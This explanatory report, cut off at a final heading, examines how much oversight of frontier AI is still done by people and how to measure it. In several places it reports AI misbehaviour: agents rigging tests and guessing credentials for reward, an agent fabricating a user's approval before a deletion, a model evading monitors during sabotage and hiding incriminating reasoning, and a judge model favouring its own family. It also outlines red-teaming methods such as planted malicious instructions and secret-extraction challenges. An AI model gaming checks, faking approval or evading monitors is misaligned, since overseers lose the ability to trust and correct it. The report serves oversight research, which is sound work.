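# How much of the oversight of frontier AI models is still done by people, and how to estimate it

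## What overseeing a frontier model involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are usually called labs. Frontier models are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more text, and can now also write software, operate a computer and work for hours on one assignment. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line, so a lab has to observe its own model to find out what it does.

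Overseeing a model means finding out what it does, judging it, and acting on that judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into understanding and informed control. The paper is about the whole process of AI research, but the distinction also works for a single model. A company can have understanding without control if it reads every log but cannot stop the model, or control without understanding if it can switch the model off but doesn't know what it is doing. People once did nearly all of this work, but models now do much of it. The human share is the part of a specified kind of oversight that people still do, and it is always measured in a stated unit, such as items, hours, money or decisions.

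Anthropic's release of a new model in September 2026 illustrates the work from end to end. The model came in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. When labs release a new model, they publish a system card that describes their tests and the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model runs to more than 200 pages. The company also publishes a periodic risk report, which covers the risks from all its models together.

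### Feedback in training

A model first learns to predict text. It can then continue a sentence, but it does not reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones. Labs train it to do both largely through reinforcement learning. Oversight consists of scoring what the model does, and the training procedure then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to a question, such as how to get a wine stain out of a wool jumper, and a paid worker picks the better one. The lab uses many such choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Labs commonly calculate the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 73%. The lab adjusts the reward model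 until its probabilities fit the workers' choices, then uses it to score new answers that no worker has seen. So even with "human feedback", a model usually does most of the scoring, based on a smaller number of human choices.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rather than a worker compares the two answers about the jumper. People still write the principle it uses to choose between them, such as "prefer the answer that warns about damage to the fabric". Human feedback in this form dates from 2017 and AI feedback from 2022.

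The industry calls the paid human part of oversight labelling, which includes ratings, model answers, attacks on the model and rubrics (scoring guides). Anthropic finds workers through data platforms and lists their tasks as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The work can be much less structured than choosing between two answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the vast majority of the people on the company's feedback platforms could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

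During training, the model also works as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps using tools. Asked to book a flight, an agent searches, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. The full record of a run, including every message, tool call and intermediate result, is called a transcript or trajectory. A program or another model typically scores the run, but somebody has to notice when the scoring goes wrong. Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff found by manual review that some practice tasks gave the model a login screen but no password, and that runs in which it guessed common credentials scored higher. The company then audited every practice environment of that type and found that about half either rewarded such hacks or made them possible. Model-based classifiers had struggled with these tasks because it is often unclear what should count as cheating in a complicated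 environment.

### Attacks and tests before release

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find harmful or unwanted behaviour. People, models or a mixture of the two can do this, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes the company's use of all three approaches. The company found that automated attackers produced many examples but tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that failed.

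Anthropic used people to assess Mythos 5.1 on questions that required scarce knowledge. Specialists in chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. The company used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan, to run attacks in volume. Shade plants malicious instructions in material that an agent will read. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 attacks on one model in one test.

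Every test also needs a grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a support agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer. Ordinary code can check whether the refund went through, but not whether the agent showed empathy or explained the outcome clearly. To judge those, the lab can use a model grader, a model that scores another model's output, here by reading the transcript against a rubric, or a person could grade the transcript instead. Anthropic treats expert human judgement as the gold standard and recommends calibrating model graders against it, since a model grader may give different verdicts on the same material from one run to the next.

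An automated behavioural audit combines attacking a model with grading its behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared. In each session, an investigator model set up a simulated situation, playing the user and often supplying the tools, and probed the model under study. A judge model then scored the session on several dozen dimensions, including fraud and flattery. Mythos 5, an earlier model, was the judge. It also served as an investigator, along with a variant of itself without safeguards. People had written most of the roughly 2,100 scenario descriptions by hand.

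### Watching agents at work

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so once agents are doing real work, labs also use monitors. These are models that read the agents' transcripts and flag those that may need attention.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a simple case. A coding agent, still in training, had to repair a program until it passed all its tests, but it sometimes rigged the tests so they would be skipped. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model given only a simple prompt, monitored the agent's actions and written reasoning and flagged the cheating. The reasoning often revealed the cheating explicitly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Staff then fixed the bugs that allowed the two most widespread hacks.

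Anthropic monitors Fable 5.1's work inside the company in a similar way, after the fact. In one run, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the agent fabricated a quotation in which the user approved. Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, so a person reading responses at random would need to read more than 10,000 to expect one case.

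A flag has no effect until a person or an automated system acts on it. For GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI also released in September 2026, the internal monitoring system pages people who can stop the work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In Codex, the company's coding agent, a second model also assesses certain commands before they run and blocks the ones it judges unsafe, without waiting for a person.

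### Reviewing the evidence and deciding

Before release, someone has to reach an overall judgement from all this. Anthropic's staff drafted an assessment of the new model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend). They then reversed the usual arrangement by having a model, Mythos 5, check their work. They gave it the near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. Its review called the draft accurate but listed some omissions, including two observations from outside testers. Anthropic accepted the broad conclusions and replied that it could not describe those two observations without the third parties' approval.

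Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but outside evaluators' findings also feed into its risk assessments and its launch decision. That decision requires judgment as well as test scores. On biological weapons, for instance, the company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace rare experts, and it kept the same biological safeguards on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor. OpenAI also runs alignment tests on Astra-class models earlier in the process, and the results can block even its own staff from using the models.

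### Doing, checking and setting the rules

People take part in every one of these stages, in three roles. They do the work themselves when they pick the better jumper answer, attack the model or read a transcript for signs of trouble. They check a model's work when they reread a sample of transcripts that a model has already graded. They set the rules that a model applies when they write the principle, the rubric or the threshold for release.

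The hours people spend checking results can understate how much the checking matters. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a researcher at Anthropic investigated and found unclear tasks, tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and automatic grading that marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive set-up for the agent, the model scored 95%.

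Rule-setting is harder to see in the records because it happens before or after the high-volume work. When a red-teaming campaign ends, OpenAI has to determine whether each example violates an existing policy or requires a new one. Those decisions then go into automated tests that are run repeatedly on later models, so any mistake in them is repeated each time.

Two correct estimates of the human share of oversight can be nearly opposite if they count different roles. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, people scored almost none of the transcripts but wrote most of the scenario descriptions.

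### Why labs use models, and why the human share matters

The most obvious reason to automate some oversight is the volume of material. Anthropic found that models had internet access during some of its cybersecurity tests, so it searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first scan looked for simple signs such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. At one minute per transcript, that review would take one person about 77 years of full-time work.

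People are also slow and expensive, and Anthropic notes that their reviews give a less reliable signal when reviewers are tired or when different people do the reviewing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, some high-risk training environments had to stay paused until someone could review them by hand.

Oversight also requires skill. The better a model gets at a specialist subject, the more a person must know to judge its output, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code by a more skilled programmer, a problem that more money would not obviously fix.

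Chan and colleagues point to decisions that depend on knowing the human share of oversight. Companies need to know whether human review is keeping pace with what their models produce, and governments may have to decide whether to require a minimum of human involvement. A promise of "human oversight" is also hard to assess without knowing whether the human reads the transcripts, checks a sample of the grades, or wrote the rubric two years ago.

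People disagree about what a falling human share would mean. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight is needed and how much a lab achieves, and they argue that automation could widen or narrow it. It could widen because fewer researchers would be available to review, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the systems that lets them spot errors, while the models produce more work to review, faster. A related worry is that models favor one another as judges, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The company also acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. This supports using outsiders more than it supports using humans, since outside evaluators can also use automated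 tools.

The optimistic case is that an automated monitor can read every transcript, while a person can read only a sample. Agents also leave logs and written reasoning, which make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. Chan and colleagues add that automated tools might do the job better or more cheaply than people, and that researchers who no longer write routine code could spend the time on oversight, though they acknowledge that researchers could also spend it on making models more capable. Much of this case depends on agents' written reasoning remaining honest. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

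Both sides can agree that the human share of oversight has fallen. They can still disagree about whether model reviewers catch what people would have caught, and about whether enough people still understand the work to notice when the reviewers miss something.

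## Deciding what to count and recording it from lab documents

An estimator first has to decide which step of the work to measure and in what unit. Depending on that choice, a single test can have a human share of 0%, 100% or several figures in between.

### Choosing a unit

In a hypothetical safety test, a lab's staff write 200 prompts that ask a model for dangerous help. A second model rewrites them in other styles to produce 800 more. A model grader scores the answers to all 1,000 prompts. Staff then check 50 of those grades, and a committee reads the results and decides whether to release the tested model.

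People wrote all of the original prompts (100%) and 200 of the 1,000 prompts in the finished test (20%). They checked 5% of the grades, gave none of the first-round grades (0%) and made the only decision (100%). All five figures are correct, so a lab that wanted to sound reassuring could publish either 100% figure, and a critic could publish the 0%.

The share of oversight done by people again depends on whether it is measured in hours or money. If writing a prompt takes nine minutes, checking a grade takes six, and five committee members each spend three hours on the decision, people spend 30 hours writing prompts, 5 checking grades and 15 on the decision, or 50 in total. If the models run for 12 hours (2 for rewriting and 10 for grading), people account for 81% of the hours. If staff cost $100 an hour and the models $5, people account for 99% of the cost.

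Now let the lab expand the same 200 prompts to 10,000, while its staff do exactly what they did before:

| Measure | Human share, 1,000 prompts | Human share, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 100% | 100% |
| Prompts in the finished test | 20% | 2% |
| First-round grades | 0% | 0% |
| Grades that people checked | 5% | 0.5% |
| Release decisions | 100% | 100% |
| Hours | 81% | 29% |
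| Money | 99% | 89% |

People did as much checking in the second version, but the checking share fell by a factor of ten because the models produced more. An estimator who records only "0.5%" can't later tell whether the models produced more or the lab cut its checking from 50 grades to 5. The record should always contain both raw numbers, here 50 and 10,000.

Counting items, such as transcripts, is the natural way to measure how much of a model's behaviour anyone looked at. But the count gives a ten-second glance the same weight as a day's investigation, and it depends on what the lab calls an item. One transcript might be a short chat or a full day of an agent's work.

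The denominator can also become so large that the share stops being informative. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives an extreme case. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person very roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. If the denominator includes all of those tokens, the human share is practically zero, even if people carefully reviewed the parts that mattered.

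Hours are a better measure of effort, at least for people. They are a much weaker measure of a model's effort, because the same model finishes sooner on faster chips, and a lab can run ten copies for one hour or one copy for ten hours. Reporting human hours as a plain number, alongside the volume of material, is usually safer than reporting them as a share of human and model hours combined.

Outsiders can sometimes see spending in contracts and company accounts, but spending also changes with prices. If the cost of running the models halves, the human share of spending goes up even though people have done no extra reviewing.

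Decisions are the right unit for determining who has authority. But there are few of them, and the share made by people stays at 100% until a lab delegates one to a model. It would still be 100% if a committee spent ten minutes on a model-written summary and approved whatever it recommended.

### The human share and the oversight gap

Even a well-measured human share doesn't show whether oversight is good enough. The framework that Chan and colleagues published in March 2026 helps explain why. It defines the oversight gap as oversight demand (what the work needs) minus oversight achieved (what the lab does). It also includes oversight capacity, which is the ability to supply oversight. Capacity depends on having people who understand the work, and the staff time and tools to act on that understanding. A lab can achieve less than its capacity allows because oversight costs money and takes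 time, or through negligence.

The framework has no absolute measure of demand. People disagree about how much speed and money to give up for safety, so Chan and colleagues look only at whether demand is rising or falling.

The human share describes who carried out the oversight that a lab achieved, and it can stay the same while the gap changes. Suppose the grader in the invented test gets 40 of its 1,000 grades wrong. Staff who check 50 grades at random will find two errors on average. If a better grader makes only 10 errors, they will find one error in every two rounds of checking on average. The human share is 5% in both cases, but the second grader needs less checking. Demand can also rise with the stakes. If the next model could give real help with a weapon, each wrong grade matters more, so checking 5% of grades may no longer be enough.

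A lab can also have capacity that it doesn't use. If twenty specialists spend the month before a release on other projects, they count toward capacity but not toward the oversight achieved, so headcounts of safety staff are weak evidence about the human share.

### What labs could measure themselves

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, four of which directly concern human review. They rate the feasibility of each but don't estimate its cost.

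The first records how researchers spend their time. Software would watch a researcher's screen, and a model would sort the activity into categories such as writing code, directing a coding assistant or reviewing AI-generated output. The lab would then report the mean and median share of time in each category. The result is in hours and would show directly whether reviewing is becoming a larger or smaller part of the job. The lab would have to build the software and persuade its staff to accept it, and Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate. The software would miss thinking that happens away from the screen and couldn't distinguish close reading from scrolling.

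Staff would fill in a survey on the use of AI when they sign off on a high-stakes decision, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model. They would record whether a model generated the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, and how, if at all, anyone oversaw the model. This partly fixes the weakness of using decisions as the unit to count, because it distinguishes a committee that weighed the evidence from one that approved a model's draft.

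Chan and colleagues list this survey among the most feasible starting points for companies but rate its feasibility as low to moderate. These assessments probably differ because the questions are easy to ask, but it is hard to agree in advance on which decisions count as high-stakes. The answers would also be commercially sensitive, and staff might play down a model's role to protect their reputations.

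Permission lists probably take the least extra work of the four. A permission list sets out which actions agents may take, such as changing production code or launching a training run, and what human approval each one requires. A lab that uses agents has to make these choices anyway, so the extra work is mostly writing them down and keeping the list up to date. But the list records only the lab's policy, and in practice the lab may grant exceptions freely or the person approving may click "yes" every time.

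The most demanding proposal is a retrospective on how well oversight worked. The lab would randomly sample AI-generated work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each sample, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much a model helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether anyone found them before the work was used. The lab could then compare defect rates between work that people reviewed and work that they didn't, which is much closer to what a regulator would want to know than just the share of work that people reviewed.

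It is also hard to do. Most outputs are partly human and partly AI-generated, so the lab would need a way to tag each part. Defects in code are fairly easy to define, but researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some of those defects may surface only years later. Comparisons between companies would be unreliable, because one company may count a quick glance as "human review" while another counts only a detailed audit.

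All four metrics depend on records inside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use public sources to estimate researcher headcount and the distribution of computing power, but neither shows who reviewed what. They also warn that companies might understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention. Outsiders therefore have to work mainly from what labs choose to publish.

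### A coding scheme for documents

The usual way to get numbers out of published text is to code it, which means sorting passages into fixed categories under written rules. Social scientists do this with interviews and newspaper articles. Five categories are enough for the human share:

| Code | When to use it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| People only | People judge every item without a model's help | "Two toxicologists scored every answer." |
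| Person helped by model | A person judges every item, but a model summarises, sorts or suggests a score first | "Reviewers read each transcript alongside an automated summary." |
| Model with a human sample check | A model judges every item and people re-examine some of them | "A model graded all answers; staff checked 50." |
| Model only | The lab names a model as the judge and mentions no human check | "A model graded all answers." |
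| Not stated | The wording leaves open who did the work | "We reviewed the transcripts." |

The last example causes the most trouble, because "we" in a lab's document can mean an employee, an employee working with a model, or a model that an employee set running.

Each row of the coder's spreadsheet should describe one step rather than one test. The invented test in this section needs five rows: writing the original prompts, expanding them, grading, checking and deciding. In each row, the coder enters the document, its date and page, the exact words (including any that limit the scope), the code, and any counts with their denominators. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitoring figures cover its "most-used internal platform" and that OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" of its deployment settings. A share calculated from either figure applies only to that part of the company's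 activity.

The model under test doesn't count as a helper, however much the tester interacts with it, because it is what the lab is overseeing. Ordinary programs, such as a script that checks whether a refund went through, are neither people nor models, so the simplest solution is to leave them out of the calculation and report separately how many steps they handled. Otherwise a lab that replaces a script with a model grader will seem to have automated something that people used to do.

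Coders should keep "not stated" as a separate category and not change it to "model only". Suppose a coder sorts 40 passages about grading and finds 6 that are people only, 4 with a person helped by a model, 8 with a model and a human sample check, 10 that are model only and 12 that are not stated. If models did all the unstated grading, people judged every item in 10 of the 40 passages, or 25%. If people did all of it, they judged every item in 22, or 55%. The estimate is therefore a range from 25% to 55%. Dropping the 12 unclear passages would give 36%, but that assumes labs are equally open about human and automated grading, and they may be more willing to mention human experts.

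That range is also a share of passages, not of answers or transcripts. A panel of three chemists and an automated audit of several thousand sessions each count as one passage. To estimate a share of items, the coder needs the counts recorded in the spreadsheet, but many passages don't include any.

### Coding real passages

The expert ratings in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 are fairly easy to classify. Specialists scored the model's help with chemical and biological attack scenarios, so the rating step is "people only". They used a model throughout, but it was the one being tested, so its use doesn't change the label.

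The same card's automated behavioural audit needs at least three rows. People wrote most of the scenario descriptions, so the human share of that step can only be recorded as above 50%. Models ran the sessions, so that step is "model only". Scoring is also "model only", unless the coder finds a passage elsewhere in the card about people checking the judge's scores. Coders should search the whole card before choosing this code.

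OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a monitoring system that pages people who can stop an agent's work. The closest code is "model with a human sample check", but these people see only what the monitor flagged, not a random sample. A random check of 50 grades can show how often a grader is wrong in either direction, but checking flagged transcripts can reveal only false alarms, because anything the monitor misses never reaches the person on call. Coders should note whether people check a random sample or one selected by a model.

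Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents can be coded in two ways. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the company read on the order of 50 transcripts a week, chosen from those the monitors flag after further automated filtering and summarising. This is a model with a human check on a selected few if the row covers all the transcripts, but it is closer to a person helped by a model if the row covers only the 50 that people read. Both codes are defensible, so the coder has to state which set of transcripts the row covers.

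Some passages can't be resolved. Pistillo and colleagues quote a disclosure that teams may "rely on model assistance for tasks that affect evaluation integrity". "Assistance" suggests that a person stays in charge, while "rely" suggests that the model's answer settles the matter. "May" could mean daily or hardly ever, and there is no count of the tasks. The safest code is "not stated", with the quotation kept in full. The passage can't contribute to a percentage, but it is still useful evidence that a lab sees this reliance as a risk.

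### Checking the coding

Because so many passages need interpretation, two people should code the same documents separately and compare results before discussing them. Suppose a second coder takes the same 40 passages and agrees with the first on 30 of them, or 75%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If the first coder used "not stated" for 12 passages and the second for 8, they would both choose it by chance about 6% of the time (30% × 20%). Doing the same calculation for all five codes and adding the results might give a chance agreement of 21%.

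Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far the coders got beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more than they would by chance. Many researchers would accept 0.68, but where the coders disagreed matters more than the score. Suppose the second coder was more willing to read vague wording as "person helped by model" and used that code 8 times instead of 4, with the same 6 passages as "people only". That coder would put the human share at 35% to 55%, instead of 25% to 55%. This kind of disagreement comes from vague documents, and the estimator should report the wider range. If one coder often chose "people only" where the other chose "model only", the written rules would need fixing and both coders should start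 again.

The coders can settle disagreements by discussion, but the published agreement score should be the one from before they talked. A language model is useful for finding passages that a person overlooked in a long document, but it is a poor choice as the only check on a human coder, particularly if it comes from the lab that wrote the document. The slight leniency that Mythos 5.1 showed towards Claude's transcripts could affect how it codes Claude's system card.

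### What the documents leave out

Careful coding can't recover information that a lab never published. The most thorough comparison among the sources here is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Simula, a Norwegian research institute. It compares the card for those models, which preceded Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the quality of the documentation rather than the models.

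The researchers found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depended on internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, very large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to customers. They found similar practices at the other labs and judged Anthropic more forthcoming than its competitors on some points, including how its models compare with rivals. An outsider therefore usually can't rerun a test to find out how much of the grading a model could have done alone, and the lab's description is often the only evidence of the human share.

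Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, where test material ends up in the training data. A change in disclosure like this can create a false trend. If a lab named its graders in one card and left them out of the next, the number of "not stated" passages would rise even if the same people did the same work. The estimator should compare only tests that both cards describe in similar detail, and mark a break in the series where the format changes.

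The headline summaries in a card can also mislead. The UK government's AI institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this in its card, but in Simula's view it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". A coder who reads only the executive summary could similarly misjudge how much of the review people did, by recording a prominent expert panel and missing the automated grading in the appendix.

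Redaction removes more information. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in the most extensive independent assessment of a lab so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. A planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was also dropped partway through. Coders should mark redacted passages separately from information a document never included, because someone does hold the redacted answer, and a regulator or a later version of the document might reveal it.

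A system card describes one model at the time of its release, so the largest omission is how the company organises its research and how much reviewing it has given to agents that work only inside the company. Pistillo and colleagues consider this a serious gap because the most capable agents are often internal. Risk reports include some of this information, so an estimator should code a lab's risk report as well as its system cards, and keep the two sets of results separate.

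### What labs have to report

Regulation could fill some of these gaps, but the current rules focus on risks and incidents. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must also describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify it.

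The part of the law most relevant to the human share requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries might describe who reviews the work of internal agents. This part is also the hardest for outsiders to use, because companies submit the summaries confidentially and the law exempts them from California's public records act.

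New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies that signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have committed to sharing a safety and security report on each model with the European Commission's AI Office. Those reports may contain more detail than a public system card, but they too go to a regulator.

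Any of these documents could include a breakdown of human and automated review. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, labs disclose voluntarily and sporadically how much of their work they have handed to agents, and each lab uses its own metrics.

California may go further. On November 18, 2026, the governor's office released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for "transparency into automated AI R&D". That phrase is broad enough that a company might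 try to satisfy it by reporting only the share of code that models write, which would not show who reviews the code. The think tank IFP makes similarly broad requests at the federal level. It asks companies to publish information on trends in the automation of AI research, and it asks Congress to legislate for transparency about how companies manage the risks.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs report an automation level for each type of research task, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. Anthropic already publishes figures on a similar scale. A common scale would make companies easier to compare, but it measures who does the research, and two labs at the same level could differ completely in how much of the result a person reads. To measure review, the proposal uses seeded-flaw tests and the time people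 take to examine and fix a problem after a monitor flags it.

Someone would also have to verify the numbers. Two recently signed California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors. If auditors get access to a lab's review logs, they could count the transcripts people opened and the grades people changed, instead of guessing what the lab means by "we reviewed".

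## Estimating the human share of red-teaming

In 2022, people wrote nearly all the attacks that leading labs used to test their models. By late 2026, models almost certainly wrote most of them, at least if the count includes attacks made during training. A more exact estimate is difficult because labs keep changing what they report. Anthropic counted attacks in 2022, OpenAI counted people in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 OpenAI reported mainly success rates.

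### The early campaigns, 2022 to 2024

Anthropic's 2022 campaign is the easiest to measure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and afterwards they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. People wrote all 38,961 attacks, so the code is "people only" and the human share by attempts is 100%.

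The workers did the conversations in sets of five and could finish at least two sets an hour. The whole dataset therefore took at most about 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. At the Mechanical Turk rate of $7.50 to $9.50 a set, the wages come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000. About 50 of the 324 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the total headcount greatly overstates how many people did most of the work.

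Researchers were already using models to attack other models that year. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a language model wrote the test questions and a classifier picked out the offensive replies, so both steps count as "model only". The method still relied on people because, according to Ganguli and colleagues, it built on an earlier dataset of about 5,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had provoked chatbots. The 2022 estimate below excludes this study because it was research rather than a lab's release testing.

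OpenAI reported the number of red-teamers rather than the number of attacks. For GPT-4, it engaged "more than 50 experts", according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. They worked in four phases between March and June 2024, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

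We can infer very little about the human share from the apparent doubling from 50 to 100 testers. A hundred people would put in about 800 hours if each spent a day on a model, and about 16,000 if each spent a month. The headcounts also leave out any work models did at the same time. By GPT-4o, OpenAI was using some of the testers' findings to generate synthetic data, and it scored the resulting tests with automated graders, human labellers or both.

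Public contests are another source of human attacks, and they can produce far more than a lab's own campaign. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a contest in which 2,800 people wrote 600,000 prompts, about 15 times as many as Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote. An estimate of the human share can therefore depend more on whether it includes contests than on what the lab does.

### How a human campaign works

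*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's staff first decide which areas need testing, using early test results and known problems, and then recruit outsiders whose backgrounds fit. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 shifted towards misleading images and bias.

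Staff then choose which version of the model the testers will see. Testing an early version without safeguards gives the lab a first idea of the risks. But early versions are harder to use and may not show everything the model can do, and some of the problems found in them will have disappeared by release. Testing the finished product shows what users will encounter, but leaves the lab less time to fix problems.

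Testers also get instructions covering the model's known abilities, its safeguards and the risks that matter most. Some explore freely, while others work from a specific threat, such as a criminal with a particular goal. They record each prompt and response, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so. The interface also affects the human share, because a tester with a chat window has to type each attack, while one with programming access can write a script that sends thousands.

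Once a red-teaming campaign has led to policy decisions, OpenAI turns some of the findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, it took testers' prompts in areas such as self-harm imagery and had GPT-4 write more like them. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the requests that broke the rules. People wrote all the original prompts, but their share of the finished test depends on how many variants GPT-4 added.

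Counting prompts also undervalues the most useful discoveries. GPT-4o's testers noticed that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. This may have happened in only a handful of many thousands of attempts, but it was a new kind of problem, and OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for it.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of campaign is slow and expensive, and that reading harmful material can hurt testers. They hoped that automated methods would let human testers concentrate on the most valuable areas. By 2024, then, a fall in the human share of attempts was part of OpenAI's plan, so the fall does not by itself show neglect.

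### Automation on the Crucible platform

The best data on how attackers outside the labs divide the work between people and software come from Crucible, a website run by the security firm Dreadnode where anyone can try to break language models, for example by getting one to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025.

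Automated approaches succeeded in 69.5% of cases and manual ones in 47.6%, where a case is all of one user's attempts at one challenge. About 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

The study is less clear about how many people automated their attacks. Its abstract gives 5.2% as a share of users, while its introduction gives it as a share of attacks. The figure appears to be a share of user-challenge pairs, each covering one user's work on one challenge. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,600 pairs, and 347 of those (5.2%) involved some automation. People worked entirely by hand in the other 95%.

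The human share of attempts was lower, because a script can make hundreds of attempts in one session. Mulla and colleagues count 18,944 manual sessions averaging 8.0 attempts each, which comes to about 152,000 attempts, or 71% of the total. But they also give an average of 472.5 attempts for the 868 automated sessions, which would make about 410,000, nearly twice as many as the whole platform recorded. At least one of the averages must be wrong or use a different definition, so 71% is only a rough figure.

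The gap in success rates probably exaggerates what automation would do for a typical user. People who can write an attack script are likely to be more skilled and more determined than people who can't. Mulla and colleagues also note a bias in the choice of challenge, since users have little reason to automate something they can solve by hand in two minutes. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user also worked by hand. Those mixed efforts succeeded less often (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%), perhaps because people who were stuck tried both methods.

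An "automated" attack on Crucible could also be a script that a person wrote, with no attacking model involved. This report's coding rules count such scripts as neither people nor models, so the study can't provide a strict human share. It does show that most people attacking language models in early 2025 still typed their attacks by hand.

Skilled people still had an edge later that year. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compares a human contest with an automated search on 29 shared scenarios. The best participant who tried all of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search. The search took 800 queries to reach 69%, while the best participant used as few as 50. The comparison is loose, though, because people had chosen where to put their effort.

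### GPT-Red

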